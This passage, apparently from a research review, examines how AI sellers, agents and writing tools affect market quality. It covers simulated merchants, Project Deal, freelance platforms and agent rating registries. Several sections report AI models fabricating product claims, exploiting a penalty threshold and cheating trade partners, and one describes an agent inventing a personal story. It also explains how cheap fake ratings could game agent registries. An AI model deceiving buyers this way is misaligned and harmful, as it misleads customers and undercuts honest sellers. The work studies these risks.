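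This penalty had the best score with all four models when the researchers added the share of buyers misled to the share of sales honest merchants lost. Honest merchants lost no sales under it, compared with 4% to 11% under the other penalties. Much of that protection comes from the threshold, which exempts the usual rate of mistaken complaints.

The penalty doesn't use the truth about a product, but the simulation generated complaints from the true amount of fabrication, so they were guaranteed to carry useful information. Complaints from buyers of contract summaries might carry much less. The penalty would take effect if a planner discovered and reported a quarter of fabricated summaries, but if fewer than 7.5% of misled planners complained, a seller could fabricate every summary without crossing the threshold.

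The penalty could also fall on sellers whose claims are true but unusual. For example, if a seller correctly reports that a contract makes the client pay for its supplier's mistakes, a planner that expects standard wording may think the summary is wrong and complain. This cannot happen in the simulation, where satisfied buyers are equally likely to complain whatever the merchant says. In a real market, a careful seller that handled many unusual contracts might receive complaints from 12% of its buyers. That is 4.5 percentage points above the threshold, so the seller would lose as much reputation as one with the same record that fabricated its claims. The loss would be larger if the seller had a good reputation, and the seller could avoid it by leaving surprising clauses out of its summaries.

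A higher threshold for unusual contracts would protect this seller, but it would also let fabricators who specialised in such contracts invent more.

### The penalty or the note

A language model may not connect a fall in sales with the features it made up. The researchers therefore gave merchants a short note after any round in which their reputation fell. Without mentioning honesty, the note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them.

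To separate the effects of the penalty and the note, the researchers used a placebo, a generic note of similar length that did not mention reputation. Merchants received it at the same times that merchants in the full system received the real note.

| Penalty | Note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting level |
| No | Generic | Within 4 percentage points of the starting level |
| Yes | Generic | Almost the same as with the generic note and no penalty |
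| Yes | About reputation and sales | 17–62 points lower than with the generic note and no penalty |

The penalty alone therefore had almost no effect. The note about reputation and sales reduced fabrication, most of all for Gemma and Llama, which fabricated most. Merchants that saw the note only after a loss went back to inventing features as soon as their reputation recovered. When the note stayed in their instructions, fabrication settled at 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama.

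The researchers conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they held back from lying only when it lost them sales. But no group in the placebo test received the real note without the penalty. The paper also reports that a version of the note shown in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note itself may have prompted caution, and the penalty may only have determined when the note appeared.

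A platform usually cannot add notes to a merchant's instructions. The merchant's operator would have to add them, and would have a reason to do so only if the penalty cost it more than the fabrications earned.

The researchers also asked merchants to exploit the threshold by fabricating as much as they could without being penalized. The merchants overshot badly, inventing 47–77% of the features they added and misleading 24–35% of buyers, and their reputations collapsed. By the paper's calculation, a merchant that judged the threshold perfectly would have misled only about 2% of buyers, so a merchant that adapted skillfully would have been harder to punish in this market but much less harmful.

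### Fixed and optimised attackers

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closest to comparing fixed and adaptive cheats under the same rules. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, each produced one of three goods and bartered for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking goods and delivering nothing. Under mediation, two agents could have a neutral program carry out their trade, so neither could cheat.

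The researchers added 16 attackers in three batches over 200 rounds. They first used simple programs that always cheated. Honest agents gained an average of 1,556 units each over the run with mediation, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to one another. The researchers then replaced the programs with AI attackers and revised their instructions through six versions. With the most effective version, honest agents gained an average of 1,350 units, 13.3% less than with the simple programs, but trade continued and they still gained in every round.

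It is unclear how much of that loss came from the attackers' adaptation. Each version ran only once, and the results ranged from a 14% gain under the first version to the 13.3% loss, so random variation could account for much of the difference. The researchers adapted the attackers by revising their instructions between runs, so the attackers did not learn within the market. Ng and Shen also tested these attackers only with mediation, so the results do not show how much worse the honest agents would have done without it.

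Mediation also solved an easier problem than the planner's. The bartered goods were identical units, so the program only had to ensure that both sides delivered. Such a program could hold a planner's payment until a contract summary arrived, but it could not check whether the seller had read the contract.

### What adapts, and compared with what

The studies differ in what changes, what causes the change and whether there is a fixed fabricator to compare it with.

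| Study | What adapts | Cause of the change | Nearest fixed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Wording and amount | One review of a past bidding session | The same models before the review |
| *Toolflation* | Claims in listings | Sales figures and rivals' listings | The vendors' original listings |
| Karten and colleagues | Names | A fixed rule | None |
| *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* | Amount | A note after a loss of reputation | Penalised merchants with a generic note |
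| Ng and Shen | Attackers' instructions | Revisions by the researchers | Programs that always cheated |

The merchants given the generic note are the closest to a matched control. They used the same models and faced the same penalty as merchants given the real note, but kept fabricating at much the same rate. However, the placebo test measured only how much merchants fabricated. When the researchers compared buyer outcomes, every merchant received the real note, so they were comparing different penalties rather than adaptive and non-adaptive fabricators.

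Bidders and tool sellers lost nothing by making false claims, and they made more of them as they adapted. Merchants that received a note about their losses made fewer false claims. Whether the quality gap widens therefore depends on whether sellers connect false claims with lost sales, as well as on their ability to adapt.

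## Experiments in which people choose or are represented by AI

AI systems or fixed formulas did most of the buying in the market experiments so far. Human buyers differ in ways that could matter. They can often do the work themselves, they may distrust a machine that does the work better than they do, and only they know whether they wanted what they bought.

### Ten systems, some of them poor

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied 330 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. They received a fixed £2.50 plus 30 coins, worth about 10p, for each right answer.

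The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, but the program then replaced all ten systems, so they could not go back to a good one.

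Without disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones. Full disclosure added the quality of each system's training data, which was low for every poor system and so made them all identifiable. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine poor systems, using a group of 30 people. The other six groups had 50 people each.

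The table shows how often a delegated answer should be right if people choose at random from all the systems or only from those with high scores. The last column combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure, using the number of delegated decisions in the paper's regressions.

| Poor systems | Right, chosen at random | Right, chosen by score | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
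| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time when working alone should always delegate in the first market, delegate in the second only with the help of the scores, and never delegate in the third. Participants' delegation rates shifted in the right direction, but by far too little.

Participants also learned little. Twice during each task, the researchers asked them how many of the ten systems were poor. They guessed too high when three were poor and too low when six or nine were, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Among participants without scores, the odds of delegating rose by about 2.5% per decision in the market with three poor systems and fell by about 1.5% in the market with nine. That fall was small, given that a person who delegated ten decisions in that market would have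 seen about eight wrong answers.

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, these participants did not know the average quality on offer, and they misjudged it even with feedback on every decision. Buyers of contract summaries, who rarely get feedback, would probably do worse.

### When a score helps and when it misleads

Accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated. With three poor systems, people who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, equal to 1.2 more right answers. The gain was 24 coins with six poor systems and only 8 with nine, and the 8-coin gain could easily be due to chance.

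The scores helped because a low score always meant a poor system. A high score was much less informative, and what it indicated depended on how many systems in the market were poor. When three were poor, seven of the eight systems with high scores were good. When nine were poor, only one of the four with high scores was good, so a person who took a 90% score at face value would have been right about 34% of the time.

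Delegation could therefore reduce earnings even with the scores. In the market with nine poor systems, the paper's regression implies that a person who delegated a whole task would earn about 79 fewer coins than an equally skilled person who delegated none of it. With three poor systems, the person who delegated would earn about 116 more.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well as poor systems became more common. They report that, with nine poor systems, the share of delegated decisions going to poor ones was 55 percentage points too high. This cannot be right, because even someone who always chose a high scorer would have picked a poor system 75% of the time, so the share could be at most 25 points too high. If people without scores chose poor systems 90% of the time, as they would by choosing at random, the regression implies that people with scores did so about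 80% of the time. In that case, people used the scores almost as well as they could have, but they should not have delegated.

### Knowing which system is good

With full disclosure, participants could always identify the one good system, and when they delegated they almost always chose it. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They would have earned 810 coins on average by delegating every decision, but they earned 147 fewer, a loss of about 49p. Judging from their earnings, they were right only about half the time on the decisions they made themselves.

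The researchers suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. Across the whole experiment, people who knew more about a task delegated less, which would fit overconfidence. People who liked technology more also delegated less, which is harder to reconcile with distrust. Willingness to take risks did not explain delegation.

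Low stakes may also have contributed. Handing a decision to the good system was worth about 4p, and a person who enjoyed spotting fake reviews might have given that up to do it themselves. Someone choosing a system to check their own skin would have much more at stake, but might also be more reluctant to trust it.

The finding comes from the smallest group in the experiment. The researchers recruited only 30 people for it because, in theory, anyone less than 90% accurate would always delegate.

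A rough estimate from the experiment is that, with nine poor systems, about 90% of delegated answers should be right with full disclosure and 23% with no disclosure. That is a gap of 67 percentage points, but participants' overall results differed by only about 30 points because people who could not see quality did most of the work themselves. Buyers who cannot do the work themselves lack this protection.

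These figures describe only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument. Prices were fixed, good systems could not leave and poor ones did not adapt, so the market could not get worse over time. The poor systems were also unusually harmful, because they answered yes-or-no questions less accurately than a coin toss would.

### Putting money behind a claim

Buyers can use a score to judge a seller's past performance. A seller can also promise to pay if a particular claim turns out to be false. Mehta and colleagues tested such staked claims with their 250 participants and report that stakes limited deception. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. It reports the same number of participants and 5,208 rounds of sales.

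Half of the participants bought in an ordinary market with seller ratings, and the other half in one where sellers could also stake money. Each participant played up to seven rounds. In each round, seven sellers offered one product each, all advertised as high quality, and the participant could buy up to three. Participants learned the true quality after paying.

A high-quality product costs 6 to make and is worth 14 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2 and is worth 6. The usual price is 10, but a seller that stakes 8 on its claim can charge 12. A buyer who receives low quality can pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the 8.

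| Product sold as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, no stake | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, no stake | 8 | −4 |
| High quality, staked | 6 | 2 |
| Low quality, staked, no challenge | 10 | −6 |
| Low quality, staked, challenge succeeds | 2 | 2, minus the fee |

A buyer who will challenge any false claim gains about 2 from a staked product whatever its quality, so the buyer does not need to know whether the seller is honest. The stake works like the liability rule in the credence goods experiment, except that the buyer has to recognise the fault and challenge the claim.

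A stake is a sign of honesty only if buyers successfully challenge more than half of a cheat's false claims. If they successfully challenge fewer, a cheat that stakes money earns more than the honest seller's 6.

As with the AI sellers' warrants, a cheat can avoid the risk by staking nothing, and it still earns 8 if it makes a sale. Stakes therefore deter cheating only if buyers avoid claims without them. Lei and colleagues likewise conclude in theory that honest sellers separate themselves from cheats when buyers refuse high-quality claims that have no stake behind them.

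### What buyers did about the stakes

The human buyers favoured products with staked claims but also bought some without. Leaving aside the effect of ratings, the working paper's regression implies that a product sold 37% of the time in the ordinary market, while in the market with stakes, a staked product sold 49% of the time and an unstaked one 19%.

Sellers paid to make their products whether or not they sold, so their profits depended heavily on these rates. In the ordinary market, a cheat would make about 1.7 per product and an honest seller would lose about 2.3. In the market with stakes, an honest seller with a stake and a cheat without one would both roughly break even. By this estimate, stakes removed the cheat's advantage without giving honest sellers a clear one. Good ratings would help honest sellers in both markets.

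The paper describes stakes as nearly twice as effective as ratings at increasing sales, but this comparison depends on how the researchers measured ratings, because ratings run along a scale while a stake is either present or absent. The researchers also randomly assigned people to markets, but not stakes to products. One seller, for example, was always honest and always staked its claims, so buyers may have been responding partly to its record.

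Staked products made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier than unstaked products in the same market, but only about 1.8 rounds earlier than products in the ordinary market. The first gap is larger because the option to stake slowed the sales of sellers that did not use it.

The experiment shows that people will pay extra for a guarantee, but total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with stakes, and buyers were worse off overall. The researchers had raised the price of staked products by 20% without giving buyers more money, which alone would cut the number of these products they could afford by a sixth. Some buyers also challenged true claims and lost the fee.

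### Whether sellers became more honest

The working paper reports a lower total volume of false claims with stakes, but a note in the draft says this result still needed statistical testing. The result is also hard to interpret because the sellers were simple programs that followed seven fixed strategies. One always cheated, one was honest until the end of the game, and one started out cheating and became honest for good after its first sale. Another began with high quality and switched after each sale.

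None of these programs could weigh a stake against the profit from lying. Those that reacted to sales could still make fewer false claims if people bought different products. The program that switched after each sale would stay honest for longer if its first product took longer to sell. A fall in false claims would therefore not show that the stakes had deterred lying. Showing that would require sellers that could choose whether to lie, as the AI sellers of Lei and colleagues could.

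The simulation also settled every challenge correctly and immediately. For a 10-cent contract summary, the stake would have to exceed 20 cents if planners discovered a quarter of fabrications, and $5 if they discovered only one in a hundred. Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, warn that people may find a false claim more believable when it is backed by money, at least until someone challenges it. If buyers rarely check the work, a challenge could take a long time to come, and a fabricator could gain credibility at little risk.

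### A stronger and a weaker representative

People may also find it hard to judge an AI agent that bargains for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings. Each employee received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without checking back with them.

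The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to be represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, and did not know which one they had. The employees exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus versions, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

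People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not randomise which deals took place, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus finding keener buyers.

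The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than the model the agents used. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more items or get significantly better prices, once the analysis controlled for their higher asking prices.

Afterwards, the employees rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly.

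The employees also ranked their results from all four versions without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage.

The ranking is weak evidence for that. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant. If 61% of people prefer the Opus result, as 17 out of 28 suggests, a survey this small would detect it only about one time in six. Some employees may therefore have noticed, but the survey was too small to show it reliably. The fairness ratings were almost identical, which supports Anthropic's reading more strongly.

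The employees were also judging more than price. They were comparing different collections of objects, and someone might reasonably prefer a cheap book they wanted over a bargain on something they didn't want. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which a simulation that assigns a fixed value to every item could easily have counted as a good purchase.

Agents also made some things up, though apparently not for profit. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online.

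### Would good agents disappear?

*Anthropic exposed AI commerce's biggest problem. We're fixing it*, a post by Oro Agents, which offers a solution to the problem, applies Akerlof's argument to these results. If people cannot tell when their agent overpays, they will not pay more for a good one. Developers will then have no reason to build good agents, and eventually only bad ones will remain.

The first step is plausible. The average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4 deals, so at the measured price differences, Opus would have been worth roughly $14 more to them than Haiku over the week. Someone who knew this might pay up to that much extra for Opus, while someone who saw no difference would choose the cheaper model.

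Project Deal did not test the remaining steps. Nobody chose or paid for an agent, and Anthropic supplied both models, so neither model could lose customers or leave the market. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but this does not show whether people would pay more for a better agent. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet to hand over the goods. Strangers might trust the agents less and would have more reason to cheat.

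The decline is not inevitable, even if no individual notices a bad deal. Anthropic could see the difference because it gave the same people different models and compared hundreds of deals. An independent tester could do the same and publish the results. Customers could then choose an agent by its average performance, provided its developer had not replaced the model since the test.

Losing the stronger agents would also do less damage than losing genuine contract summaries. When Opus sells a bicycle for more, the seller gains what the buyer loses, and these gains would largely cancel out if everyone had Opus. Opus's extra deals could create real value, although some may have been taken from people represented by Haiku.

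A proper test of the decline that Oro Agents predicts would let people choose and pay for their agents over several rounds, and let developers replace good models with cheaper ones. Half the customers would see how each agent had performed in earlier deals, and the other half would see only their own results. If good agents disappeared only from the second group's market, that would be evidence for the prediction.

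## Evidence from markets in operation

In all the experiments so far, researchers built the markets and chose the prices, the rules and often how the sellers behaved. Some other evidence comes from markets that people use for real business. On freelance websites, people sell their own work, but AI writes many of their applications. In the ERC-8004 registries, the sellers are AI agents, and other accounts rate them.

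### Signals that cost something

Spence's theory of signalling, in which a degree reveals ability because it is easier for able workers to earn, also applies to job applications. Suppose a coder can raise their expected earnings by $2 by tailoring an application to the job. An able coder quickly understands what the job involves and can write the application in $1 worth of time, while a weaker coder would need $3 worth. Only able coders will tailor their applications, so the employer can identify them that way, even though the application does not improve the coder's work.

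If a language model can write the letter without any effort from the coder, every coder sends one and the employer has to guess at quality again. This happens even if every sentence in the letters is accurate, because the employer can no longer infer anything from the effort behind them. In Mittal's model of credentials, this corresponds to the extra cost of faking the credential falling to zero.

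### What employers paid for tailoring

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a brief written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

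The researchers measured tailoring by having Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, compare proposals with job descriptions. The model scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task's complexity, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. Total scores range from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

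| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star completion per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

(Apart from the number of applications, the later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.)

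All these figures come from real applications, hires and ratings, although the last two rows rely on statistical models to interpret the data. Before ChatGPT, a worker whose score was one standard deviation higher was as likely to win the job as a similar worker who bid $25.67 less, where the average bid was about $149. After ChatGPT, that amount was 42% lower. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of a single point fell further, from about $9 to about $3.

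A tailored letter had been informative because it took time, and workers who took the time tended to do better work. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. This averaged less than a minute and a half, so even very little effort can apparently support a signal. When the same worker spent twice as long, the score rose by about 0.4 points.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes freelancers' proposals at the click of a button. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, and those that took twice as long scored about 0.2 points lower. For proposals written without the tool, doubling the time still added about 0.35 points, so Galdin and Silbert's conclusion that effort no longer predicts the score is too strong. Employers, however, could not see which proposals came from the tool.

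The five-star ratings are the study's closest measure of work quality. Among hired workers, a higher score at first predicted a better result but later did not. A rating is only the client's opinion, though, and some clients cannot judge code. The overall completion rate fell only to 99% of its earlier level. That does not rule out worse hiring, because language models may have made the same workers better at coding.

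### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing cover letters as a signal by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the letters from the model. In this simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. They estimated the model entirely from pre-ChatGPT data, so these changes are simulated rather than observed on Freelancer.com.

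In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job. The worker chooses a bid and how much time to spend on the proposal. As in Spence's theory, spending this time is less burdensome for more able workers. Employers see the bid, the proposal and characteristics such as the worker's country and reputation. They hire the applicant who offers the best expected value, or nobody.

The researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from the time workers spend on proposals. They estimate how much extra time on a proposal improved the chance of being hired. If a worker spent longer than that gain would normally justify, the researchers assume the worker minded the extra time less, and they take this as a sign of ability. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports this assumption. But a worker who had nothing else to do would also look able.

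The estimated correlation between ability and the proposal's score is 0.55. Country, reputation and time of arrival explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so without letters employers have little information except price. That favours weaker workers, because more able workers tend to have higher costs, although the correlation between ability and cost is only 0.19. The table shows the simulated change in how often employers hire the most and least able workers.

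| | Lowest fifth of costs | Highest fifth of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth of ability | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able but expensive workers lose the most, since a good letter used to justify their price. (The 38.6% rise starts from a low level, as employers seldom hired weak and expensive workers before.)

The average winning bid falls from $108 to $103, and workers' combined gain falls by 4%. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower prices make up for weaker workers. This suggests the lost ability was worth roughly $5 a job to them. A study that measured only employers' welfare would have missed the fall in quality.

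The simulation removes all the information in the letters, but employers in 2024 were still paying something for that information, so the simulation may overstate the effect up to that point. It could also understate the long-run effect, because it has the same workers keep applying, whereas in Akerlof's model good sellers eventually leave.

### A tool that writes the letter

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool. Their data cover 5.5 million applications for about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. Freelancer.com launched the tool without warning and offered it only to members on certain paid plans, so they could compare workers with and without access. After the launch, about 17% of all applications used the tool.

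They measured tailoring more simply, by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by an estimated 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The callback estimate is imprecise, and the benefit of access faded after two months. Some of the extra callbacks would probably have gone to workers without the tool who were competing for the same jobs.

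Workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, so letters revealed less about who had written them. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues call these falls in correlation, but the figures are for the regression slope, which is the extra chance of a callback or offer for a given increase in keyword overlap. Letters also seem to have become more varied, so the correlation itself probably fell by less. The same distinction explains why Galdin and Silbert's results show a fall of 42% when measured per standard deviation and nearly two thirds when measured per point.

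Cui and colleagues explain the change with a small model in which the AI tool adds a fixed amount to the quality of any letter. The better a letter is, the more likely it is that the worker used the tool, so employers discount good letters the most. In their numerical illustration, half the workers have the tool. Before it arrives, employers infer from a letter two points above average that the worker is one point above average. Afterwards, by their formula, employers infer from the same letter that the worker is only about 0.66 points above average, even if the worker wrote it unaided.

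This model probably accounts for only part of the fall. If 17% of letters receive a boost of 1.4 standard deviations, the link between letters and expected ability weakens by at most about a quarter in the model, averaged over all letters. The model leaves out that weak writers gain more. Some workers probably also used ChatGPT or GPT-4, though the researchers could not observe this use, and employers may have become suspicious of polished letters in general.

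Most workers barely edited the tool's drafts, and more than three quarters of AI-assisted applications were submitted within a minute. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, a large difference given the 0.6% average. This could be because workers took more care over jobs that already suited them. But extra time with the tool was associated with lower tailoring scores in Galdin and Silbert's data, so employers may have been responding to something in the edited letters that neither measure of tailoring captures.

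### Reviews and prices

Employers who trust letters less can rely more on a worker's record. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's rank on the platform, which depends on past reviews, became about 5% more strongly linked to callbacks. They found no change in its link to job offers or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed job.

Galdin and Silbert's later data suggest a bigger shift. Among the applications that employers probably looked at, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. Part of the increase may be due to the surge in applications, because the platform lists applicants mainly by reputation and an employer with 63 applicants may read only the first few.

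It is unclear how good a substitute reviews are. In the structural model, reputation is a weak predictor of ability. But the study's regressions on completed jobs imply that a one-standard-deviation better reputation went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in five-star completions before ChatGPT and 7 points afterwards. The equivalent rise for the proposal's score was at most about 5 points in either period. Ability in the model may mostly reflect how well a worker suits a particular job, while good reviews may identify people who answer messages and finish on time. Reviews are also no help in judging newcomers, and 84% of the workers who applied in the later period had never won a job on the platform.

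Price has also gained influence. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, another freelance website, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each worker's hourly rate and human capital (the skills, education, experience and reviews in their profile) to predict how much work that person would get, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction.

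After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of human capital fell by about 7.8% in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to categories with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over time. In the more exposed categories, workers with strong profiles also lost more of their advantage in winning contracts, and demand moved further towards cheaper workers.

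Siddiq and Zhang think cheaper workers have gained because AI has made workers' output more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for a better worker. Adverse selection would also favour cheaper workers, but because clients could no longer identify the better ones. Clients would then get worse work, whereas they lose nothing if Siddiq and Zhang are right. The data contain contracts and profiles but no independent measure of the work, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. Degrees and past reviews are harder to fake than a cover letter, which slightly favours Siddiq and Zhang's explanation.

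The sample also leaves out any good workers who had given up and closed their accounts before the profiles were collected in March 2026. These workers are among the people who matter most for Akerlof's argument.

Employers on Freelancer.com appear to have given more weight to reviews, while employers on Upwork gave less weight to human capital, which includes reviews. Both findings can be true because the Upwork figure combines reviews with everything else in the profile and compares job categories. On both websites, employers came to rely less on information that had helped them tell workers apart.

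### When writing help does no harm

Help with writing does not always make hiring worse. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in a similar labour market, in which some workers had software that mostly corrected spelling and grammar. Those workers did better at finding work, and their employers were no less satisfied. If clean writing had been a signal of ability, the employers should have been less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the result contradicts Spence's theory.

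One possible reason is that good grammar was never much of a signal. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailored applications but not detectably for general qualities such as clear English. Correcting mistakes may simply help employers understand what a worker offers. Galdin and Silbert similarly expect AI to help when the writer wants to inform the reader, but to cause problems when the writer wants to persuade.

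In an experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, which Cui and colleagues describe, generative AI made employers less accurate at judging job applicants and investors less accurate at judging startup pitches. The researchers had told the employers which applicants used AI, so labelling AI-written letters may not be enough to restore the lost information.

The sellers in all these labour markets were people. The Freelancer.com studies support the claim that buyers are worse at telling good sellers from bad ones when AI makes a signal easy to produce. They do not show AI sellers displacing genuine ones, and they contain no evidence that anyone fabricated the work. A client can also try a finished website, whereas a planner that buys a contract summary has less to test.

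### How AI agents are rated

The sellers in the ERC-8004 registries are, or claim to be, AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all of the roughly 155,000 ratings on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

Any account can rate an agent, except the agent's owner or operators. A rating consists of a number and two labels that the reviewer makes up, such as "uptime" or "trust". The reviewer can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment or a reference to the task the agent performed. The registry can calculate an agent's average rating, but it does not impose a common scale. Some reviewers use 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, and several hundred ratings on the Base network record an agent's revenue.

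| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some reviewers may have bought something without attaching the proof. To check this on Base, the researchers looked for the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% of reviewers had sent one to anyone during the period. The rest could have paid another way or used a free service, but most of them were probably not paying customers.

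The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. That source could be an exchange or a platform that sets up accounts for its users, so sharing one does not prove cheating. The largest groups look more suspicious because they worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels.

### Ratings as a substitute for visibility

A planner that cannot judge a contract summary can look at the seller's ratings, but these help only if the reviewers bought the work and found out whether it was good. On Freelancer.com, clients rate workers after a job, and their ratings help predict how later jobs turn out. In the agent registries, a planner usually cannot even tell whether a reviewer was a customer.

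A seller can also offset an honest complaint at very little cost, without changing its name. Suppose a planner discovers that a seller invented a contract summary and gives it a score of 0, the seller's only rating so far. Nine ratings of 100 from other accounts would raise the average to 90. At the median cost on Base, about a quarter of a cent per rating, this would cost the seller 2.4 cents. A single rating of 180 would have the same effect, as the registry sets no practical limit on rating values. In the earlier example, where planners discover a quarter of fabrications, the seller gains 20 cents for every complaint it has to offset.

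The same weakness can hurt honest sellers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. If a rival can destroy a good record for less than a cent, a seller has less reason to keep reading the contracts.

The researchers did not hire any agents or check their output, so none of this measures the quality of the agents' work. A rating without proof may be accurate, and an agent with only suspicious ratings may do excellent work. The data also do not show how many buyers the ratings misled. Among the agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median agent had received only 70 cents.

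The ERC-8004 standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which would come closer to showing the quality of that work, but the registry was not yet running on these blockchains. The researchers recommend requiring each rating to be linked to a settled payment or a confirmed task, which would exclude reviewers who had never dealt with the agent. But a seller could still buy from itself through another account and lose only the fees, and a genuine customer could give full marks to an invented summary that looked right.
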